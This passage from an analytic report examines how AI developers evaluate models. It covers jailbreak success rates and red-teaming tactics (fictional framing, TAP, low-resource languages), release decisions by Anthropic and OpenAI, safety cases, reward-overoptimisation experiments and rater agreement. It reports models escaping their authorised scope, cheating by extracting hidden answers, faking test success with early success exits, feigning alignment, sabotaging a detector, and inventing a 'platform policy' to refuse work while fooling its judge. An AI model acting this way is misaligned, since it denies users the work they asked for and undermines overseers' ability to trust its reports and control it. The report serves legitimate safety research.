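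Human raters, by contrast, preferred MAI-Thinking-1 on 49% of tasks and Sonnet 4.6 on 45%, with ties on the rest. If one rater judged each of the 1,276 tasks, the sampling error on that four-point lead is about five points either way. Raters also scored the strength of their preference from −1.5 to 1.5, and the average of 0.07 ± 0.06 favours MAI-Thinking-1 only narrowly. Against Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% of comparisons and lost 52%.

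Microsoft AI also had the raters score separate qualities on a scale from −1 to 1. MAI-Thinking-1 led Sonnet 4.6 by 0.11 on conciseness and relevance and by 0.08 on style and tone. Differences in factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions were within noise. Raters therefore saw no clear difference in how well the models followed instructions, although MAI-Thinking-1 had scored 69 to Sonnet's 50 on IFBench, a benchmark of that skill.

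The raters' preference for the model's style is less surprising, because the company had penalised overlong responses and poor style during RL. These ratings came from people rather than the AI judges used in training, so they are fairly good evidence that the training improved the writing for readers and didn't just raise the judges' scores.

Benchmark scores and human ratings can differ without either being wrong, because they can cover different tasks. The people who rated MAI-Thinking-1 saw everyday tasks such as brainstorming and summarising, and Microsoft AI left out any that needed tools or a coding environment. Several of the benchmarks on which the model was outscored test coding and tool use. Developers still have to decide which kind of work matters more for the product.

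### Safety tests that lead back to training

In Microsoft AI's internal safety evaluation of MAI-Thinking-1, AI judges measured how often the model responded safely to high-risk prompts and how often it answered low-risk ones. Microsoft AI reports that the model beat Sonnet 4.6 on at least one of these measures in five of eight categories of harm. A model could achieve this by refusing more prompts of both kinds. Taken literally, the claim also means that MAI-Thinking-1 was no better than Sonnet 4.6 on either measure in the other three categories.

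The company then ran about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The success rates were:

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the prompt | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Adaptive or multi-turn attack | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

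The figures for the other companies' models include the effect of those companies' safety filters, so the comparison isn't between the models alone. Microsoft AI describes its model's rates as low and comparable with those of Sonnet and Opus, but matching competitors is a weak standard when more than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeed. If four such attacks succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 71%.

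Red teamers looked for weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts would miss. In fifteen rounds during development, internal testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios of 5 to 10 turns each. The same few tactics kept working, including fictional framing, false credentials and slow escalation from a harmless request. Microsoft AI turned these findings into training data. By the end, attacks in its priority categories succeeded about 22% less often overall, about 44% less often for jailbreaks and 20% less often for mental health. These reductions are relative, so if half the attacks had worked at the start, a 22% reduction would leave 39% still working.

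Independent testers found that MAI-Thinking-1 was vulnerable to Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and discards the least promising versions. Microsoft AI then used TAP-style attacks to find prompts that defeated the current model, and trained on them. The model became much harder to break with TAP. However, the company's jailbreak tests also include TAP among their adaptive attacks, so a good result on those attacks partly reflects training against the same method.

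The testers also got the model to produce content in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. More training closed a significant part of this gap, and the developer released the model despite the remaining weakness.

Gaps in testing meant that some risks could not have stopped the release. Internal red teaming did not cover tool use, although Microsoft AI had trained a specialist model for agentic work. Independent red teaming did not include structured tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

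### The evidence behind Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic does run tests of dangerous capabilities and compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's risks to the precautions it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gives these conclusions among others:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
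| It can help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Test results, and staff judgement of which weaknesses are disqualifying | Expanded biological safeguards |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Internal measures of research speed, staff judgement and outside tests | Did not block release |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, is low | An automated audit and a written risk report | Did not block release |
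| It shows no sign of developing novel cyber-attack abilities | Internal test suite | Stricter cyber safeguards for now |
| It refuses malicious requests in agentic tasks less often than the other models tested | Tests without the safeguards used in the product | Recorded |

Strong results on dangerous tasks led Anthropic to add restrictions when it released its models. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, on every cyber test in the card, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Safety then depends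 on the filters as well as the model, and if a filter fails, users can reach the dangerous capabilities that the tests found.

The conclusion about misalignment relies most on automation. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit its most comprehensive alignment test and says Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. Franzen says in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if a model passed 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would extend to about 0.15%. At a million uses a day, that could mean up to 1,500 failures daily, assuming the scenarios resemble real use.

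In a separate test of whether the model respects its limits, Opus 5.5 tried to get around them about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and "self-reported", presumably meaning that the model disclosed it. That is reassuring about the attempts Anthropic found, but it is little evidence that the test would catch an attempt the model concealed. Anthropic acknowledges that current tests can't identify every failure before release.

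Anthropic also reported that the new model gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly on illegal substances, and did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. It did better in long conversations about biological weapons. A developer has little reason to invent bad results, so the declines are among the more believable parts of the card. They also show that Anthropic doesn't require a new model to be at least as safe as the last one on every measure.

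### Thresholds that depend on judgement

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic ruled out the higher level for Opus 5.5 because it still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This is a reasonable way to read mixed results, but another expert could weigh the same weaknesses differently.

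Comparing each model only with an earlier one can also hide a large total gain. If each of five releases were 5% more capable than the last, the total gain would be 28%. A developer needs a fixed threshold to notice that total, and Anthropic has changed its own. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that the threshold for novel weapons once covered any model that could significantly help people trying to make them. It now covers only a model that can stand in for scarce human experts. He calls this a weakening, because the new standard is strictly harder to meet, and he rejects Anthropic's description of it as a clarification. A vague threshold may well need revision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient for the company when the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the scores.

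Judgement matters even more for the automation of AI research. Anthropic says its internal measures don't show that AI has doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. To attribute a speed-up to AI, the company has to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without it, which nobody can observe. For Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, the formal tests could no longer rule out the higher risk level. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic went ahead with the release on the basis of a survey of its employees. People who use a model every day may know more about it than can be learned from a test on which it scores near the maximum, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

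By his account, one internal team tests for particular capabilities and another criticises its findings. The results then go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive makes the final decision. The second team is a useful check on careless reasoning, but it is less able to correct flaws in the tests themselves. thezvi describes Opus 4.6 as mostly evaluated by Claude. If the model under test and the model that grades it misjudge the same behaviour, human reviewers may receive scores that show no problem.

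### What outside testers can check

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before release. It tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. METR's evidence therefore supports the conclusion about AI research, while the conclusion about misalignment relies on Anthropic's own assessment.

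METR did the work without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. In June, OpenAI had more control over METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. Both arrangements give testers access they wouldn't otherwise have, but make them somewhat less independent.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows how much a score can depend on how the tester treats cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester drops those tasks. With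 a threshold of 60%, the result would depend on which method the tester chose. Cheating is also evidence about alignment, so a developer who discards those runs to get a clean measure of capability should still count them when assessing alignment.

In a November 2026 METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. As measurement gets harder, a release decision depends more on judgement, even if the developer runs as many tests as before.

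### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI treated an alignment failure as a reason not to release a capable model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do (its authorised scope).

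Anthropic measured the same broad quality when it counted how often Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits. Anthropic found a large improvement and released its model, whereas OpenAI found the behaviour too unreliable and held its model back. Without a shared test, nobody can tell from these decisions which model was safer, or whether either company would have approved the other's.

OpenAI's cancelled release shows that a developer can abandon a commercial plan because of internal alignment test results, but not how often this happens. System cards are a poor guide to the frequency because developers normally publish them for models they release, so the cards cover few models that failed. The cancellation also doesn't establish that OpenAI had fixed a threshold in advance.

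### What a safety case would have to join

OpenAI also proposed in September 2026 that developers should need a safety case before a frontier training run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A list of test scores isn't enough, because the developer has to explain why the scores justify the conclusion. For a training run, the argument would have to join at least four kinds of evidence:

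1. Capability tests of the current checkpoint, with reasons to believe that the model isn't hiding what it can do.
2. Alignment tests of how it behaves, including when it has a chance to break a rule.
3. Tests of the sandbox, monitoring and security that must contain the model if the alignment tests are wrong.
4. A forecast of how much the model could change before the next round of tests.

The forecast matters when a developer approves continued training, because training will change the weights and the resulting model doesn't exist yet. In a release decision, the weights are already final.

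Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also argues that its list of threats is sufficient. The system card for Opus 5.5 relies on this report for its overall judgement that misalignment risk is low.

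Anthropic's argument that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" combines four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of the actual training process and an alignment assessment. Anthropic says each one alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from all four is sound if they are reasonably independent. If the odds of misalignment start at even and each piece of evidence divides them by three, four independent pieces reduce the probability to about 1.2%. If all four miss the same kind of misalignment, the probability falls only to 25%.

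Testing safeguards only on cooperative models can understate risk. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and safeguards have a 20% chance of failing against a misaligned model, the combined risk is 1%. But if the 20% came from tests on cooperative models, and a misaligned one would defeat the safeguards 80% of the time, the risk would be 4%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could distort both the alignment and safeguard results.

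An independent reviewer can look for such shared weaknesses if the developer discloses enough. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. When Anthropic released the model, it had promised the report but not yet delivered it, and METR's review followed in March. A safety case could determine whether training continues only if the review took place before the run resumed and the reviewer had the power to stop it.

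## Controlled experiments: training against one signal and against several

Developers run release tests on a nearly finished model, so the tests can't show when during training the reward stopped tracking quality. Finding that point requires a measure of true quality throughout training, and human ratings cost too much to collect at every step. Most researchers therefore use a large model, the "gold" judge, in place of human raters. It compares pairs of responses, and the researchers train a weaker scorer, the proxy, on its choices. They then train the policy against the proxy alone and score its responses with both the proxy and the gold judge. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimising.

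In such an experiment the gold judge is right by definition, which makes the measurement possible but leaves out any errors human raters would have made.

### How far training can push one reward model

OpenAI introduced this design in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Its gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n selection (sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score) and by RL. Two simple curves fitted the gold score:

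$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting model and $d$ measures the distance from it. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how fast they shrink. Both values differ by method.

The gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The gain from RL peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance.

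In practice, best-of-n loses its gains much more slowly than RL, because its KL divergence is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the gold score peaked at 19 samples, the whole gain would disappear only at about 8,000. Without a KL penalty, RL's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose gold score peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting score by about step 2,700.

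The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models did better. In RL, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With $\alpha = 1$, for instance, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the highest gold score by 32% and lets training go 65% further before the score starts to fall. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

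At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

OpenAI also used the RL curve to estimate how much fresh feedback would help. If a developer splits the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model on new comparisons between rounds, the predicted gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and OpenAI didn't test it. Still, it gives a reason to collect new preferences in each round, as Meta did for Llama 3.

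DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of a gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weak. Correcting the objective for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

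OpenAI found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget limits the gain because a policy close to its starting point can't be very selective. The data limit it because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%. Ten times as much data justifies a KL budget only about 2.3 units larger.

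Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold score depends on data, using a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variance in that score, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth than for the square root specifically. The researchers also located each peak using the gold score, which a developer training on human preferences doesn't have.

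### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several proxies used together, called an ensemble, are harder to exploit than one. They fine-tuned five copies of one small pretrained model on the same comparisons and changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

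They compared three ways of combining the scores. In this constructed example, one proxy greatly overrates a flawed response, while all five agree about a sound one:

| Rule | Reward | Flawed response, scored 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Sound response, scored 1.2 by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Average minus half the variance | 1.08 | 1.20 |

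The mean favours the flawed response, and the two cautious rules favour the sound one.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules beat single reward models. With a 44-million-parameter proxy, the final gold score improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimisation occurred with the mean when the labels were noisy, but never with the cautious rules.

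Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with RL. The cautious ensemble rules reduced it, but they needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble and the penalty complemented each other here, because the ensemble limited the errors and so let the policy move further under a weaker penalty. The ensemble also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

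Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human annotations. They studied how different the members of an ensemble have to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This produced 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles.

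The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but their scores diverged once a policy was optimised against one of them. For Reddit summaries and helpful answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. A reward model overrated the responses it had selected, and others that shared its pretraining overrated them to a lesser degree. Models with different pretraining scored the same responses clearly lower. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share many errors inherited from pretraining. Averaging helps more when the models are pretrained separately, because their errors are less correlated.

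The difference showed in the results. With the largest reward models and best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, responses beat those of the starting model this often:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

The evaluator for these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data. The ensembles still performed better, but the PaLM 2 evaluations showed more reward hacking in RL than the T5 evaluations had. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward model can evidently miss some reward hacking.

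Even the ensembles with different pretraining failed when all their members made the same mistake:

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. In the human data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- In training for better Reddit summaries, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post.
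- In training for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

The raters had shown no preference for lists, so the error didn't come from the labels. The reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same direction once the policy moved away from the responses they had learned from. An ensemble can penalise responses on which its models disagree, but the models mostly agreed on these. Changing the random seed also makes the models differ much less than a developer could, since all five had the same architecture and drew on the same body of text.

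Cautious rules for combining scores mattered less in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments than in Coste and colleagues'. The plain mean usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. The lowest score also means little when each reward model's scores have a different zero point for each prompt, so they added a term to the loss that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards zero.

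### Where each part of a reward stops helping

Every member of an ensemble is meant to measure the same thing. Developers also add up scores for different qualities, and each score can stop tracking overall quality at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for these points in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of a gold judge, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

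The researchers first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell, with a turning point they call the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked away from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated, so optimizing one also changed the other. A limit that developers find for one scorer may therefore be wrong once they add a second scorer to the reward.

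Their remedy replaces fixed weights with weights that respond to training. Let $v_i$ be the policy's average score on reward $i$, $\theta_i$ that reward's proxy point, and $v_0$ a main objective, such as staying close to the starting model. The method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu \ge 0}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

The weight $\mu_i$ grows while reward $i$ is below its target, the proxy point, and shrinks once the reward is above it. When every reward has reached its target, training optimizes only the main objective.

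If a reward's weight can't go below zero, training can't push that reward back down, so it may rise past its proxy point as the policy improves on another reward. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a version that holds each reward at its target and allows negative weights. They report that constraints kept each reward within its useful range and improved the evaluation score.

The drawback is that developers must first find the proxy points, which requires the measurement of true quality that they lack. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes adapting the method to a single reward model based on a language model by repeatedly training policies without a KL penalty, comparing them with a gold model and then taking the most conservative threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues offer a variant that needs only a single run to search for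 the points, but it also has to query the ground truth. If human raters supplied the ground truth, either method would need new ratings whenever the reward or the task changed.

### Using one AI judge to check another

Many recent recipes replace the reward model with an AI judge that reasons before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning makes the judge safer to train against. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The trained judges were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output the score directly, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores and were then trained with RL that rewarded accurate scores. The researchers then used GRPO to train policies of 4 to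 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

With every judge that didn't use reasoning, the policies reached almost the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When the policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

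In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. A policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote a line saying the response had ended, a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave this response a high score. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 responses the researchers inspected.

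Earlier trials had produced manipulative responses, so the gold judge's instructions already included a warning against them. The researchers tried several further changes to counter this trick, but it still worked on the judge.

The trick also worked on an outside benchmark. Arena-Hard-V2 uses a different set of prompts and asks a judge, here GPT-4.1, to compare each response with one from a baseline model. The researchers also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, and it learned similar tricks, including false claims about what the user had asked for. Both policies scored well against much stronger models:

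| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

Anyone who saw only these scores would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about as well as o3. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the trick doesn't always work. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge are both OpenAI models, and a judge from another company might have been harder to exploit.

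Liu and colleagues also varied how the judges learned. The table compares how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed examples, where 100 is perfect agreement, with what happened when policies trained against it:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
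| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed examples didn't predict whether training against it would succeed here. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, yet their policies had opposite outcomes. A developer who chose the judge with the highest accuracy on a benchmark of these fixed responses would have picked one that failed.

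The two groups differed in their access to the gold judge's reasoning. Copying that reasoning probably gave the smaller judges the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses could then get high scores from both judges, which would explain why the gold score rose. When the judge used in training had different weaknesses, exploiting them did not earn the policy high scores from the gold judge.

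A falling score from a second AI judge is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising score is weak evidence that the model has improved. This matters for recipes such as DeepSeek-V4's, where the model being trained grades responses itself, and for any release test whose judge resembles the one used in training. Liu and colleagues recommend against relying on one judge or one benchmark, and suggest combining several judges and training them on adversarial responses. Reading a sample of the outputs would take fewer resources, and it is how they found the problem.

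### Whether later safety training repairs an earlier flaw

Developers also expect later stages of training to correct what earlier stages got wrong. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. One of the tricks is to end the test program early with a success code, so that failing code appears to pass.

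The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, such as feigning agreement with its developers' goals and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts. After this training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The training made the remaining problem harder to find, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

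Three remedies worked:

- Stopping the model from cheating in the first place prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Safety training on a more varied set of prompts was effective where chat-like prompts alone were not.
- Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely broke the link between cheating and other misbehaviour. The model still learned to cheat.

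Only the second of these is applied after training on the flawed reward, and it worked by covering more kinds of situations. The other two act while the flawed reward is still in use. This is a reason to fix a known loophole rather than rely on safety training to correct its effects later.

Anthropic chose vulnerable environments and supplied the knowledge of how to exploit them, so the study can't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that the mechanism works in environments a developer really used, which none of the gold-judge experiments can do.

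### How far the small experiments carry over

The gold judge is itself a model, or in one case a formula, and the policies are small:

| Experiment | Stand-in for true quality | Scorers trained against | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | 6B reward model | 3M to 3B | 1.2B and 6B |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | 7M to 1.3B | 1.4B |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger T5 model and PaLM 2 | 220M to 3B | T5-large and a small PaLM 2 |
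| Moskovitz and colleagues | Average of automatic text measures | METEOR and an intent classifier | GPT-2 |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 1.7B to 14B | 4B to 8B |

If the gold judge and the proxy share a weakness, the experiment counts the resulting bad responses as good, which can make the problem look smaller than it is. OpenAI's researchers gave this as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Liu and colleagues' first result was an extreme case, and only reading the responses revealed it.

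Because these experiments used smaller models than production systems do, they could overstate or understate overoptimisation in production. Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation in every experiment that varied their size, so production reward models may stay reliable for longer. But production policies are also more capable and may find tricks that smaller ones can't. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Four years later, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to deceive a judge with 120 billion, though the experiment doesn't show whether the deception was intentional.

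The ensemble experiments may also understate what developers gain from combining different signals. Their reward models all had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, so they were likely to share errors. A unit test and a human rater probably share fewer errors than two T5 models do. None of these experiments measured the gain directly by training one policy against a full production mixture of signals and others against each signal alone, then having people judge the results.

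## Measurements of human review

Real raters make mistakes, unlike the gold judges in the controlled experiments, and many of them make the same mistakes. How much these mistakes harm a model depends on who reviews its responses and what the developer asks them to do.

### Three kinds of review and their cost

Paid annotators usually compare two responses and choose the one they prefer. This is a fairly cheap way to measure a reader's impression, often after a few minutes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the overall quality of a pair of responses and £0.60 to check a pair for specific errors. Unusable work can raise the cost. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how well people and language models interpret the word "they", researchers discarded the answers of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the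 cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

Domain experts measure whether work meets a professional standard by writing rubrics, applying them or comparing responses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour if a data company recruited them and at $1,000 an hour if they worked for partner law firms. At the lawyers' median speeds, one rubric score costs about $10 at the lower rate and $79 at the higher one. One comparison costs $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one.

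A developer's own staff also judge a model by using it. They can notice problems that no rubric lists. For example, some testers felt that the 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off. Developers seldom publish how often such judgements agree or are right, so most measurements of human review concern annotators and experts.

### How often raters agree

In an early project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's training raters did.

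Newer papers report similar figures. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, compares annotators' judgments on 300 pairs of responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, tests whether people make the same judgments again three days later.

| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters | 73% |
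| InstructGPT's raters who supplied no training data | 77% |
| Annotators in *TaP* | Nearly 80% |
| Lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, with the majority of the other lawyers | 66% |
| The same person three days later, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the responses, so their figure measures agreement about levels of quality. The repeat test covered only 75 comparisons by ten people, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. Still, people chose the same side again 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Some disagreement between raters therefore probably comes from uncertainty rather than differences in taste.

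Raw agreement also needs comparing with chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. When each of two responses wins half the time, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 80% gives 0.60. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements, yet kappa was −0.01. Nearly every item had the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77%.

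### What 70–80% agreement means for a reward model

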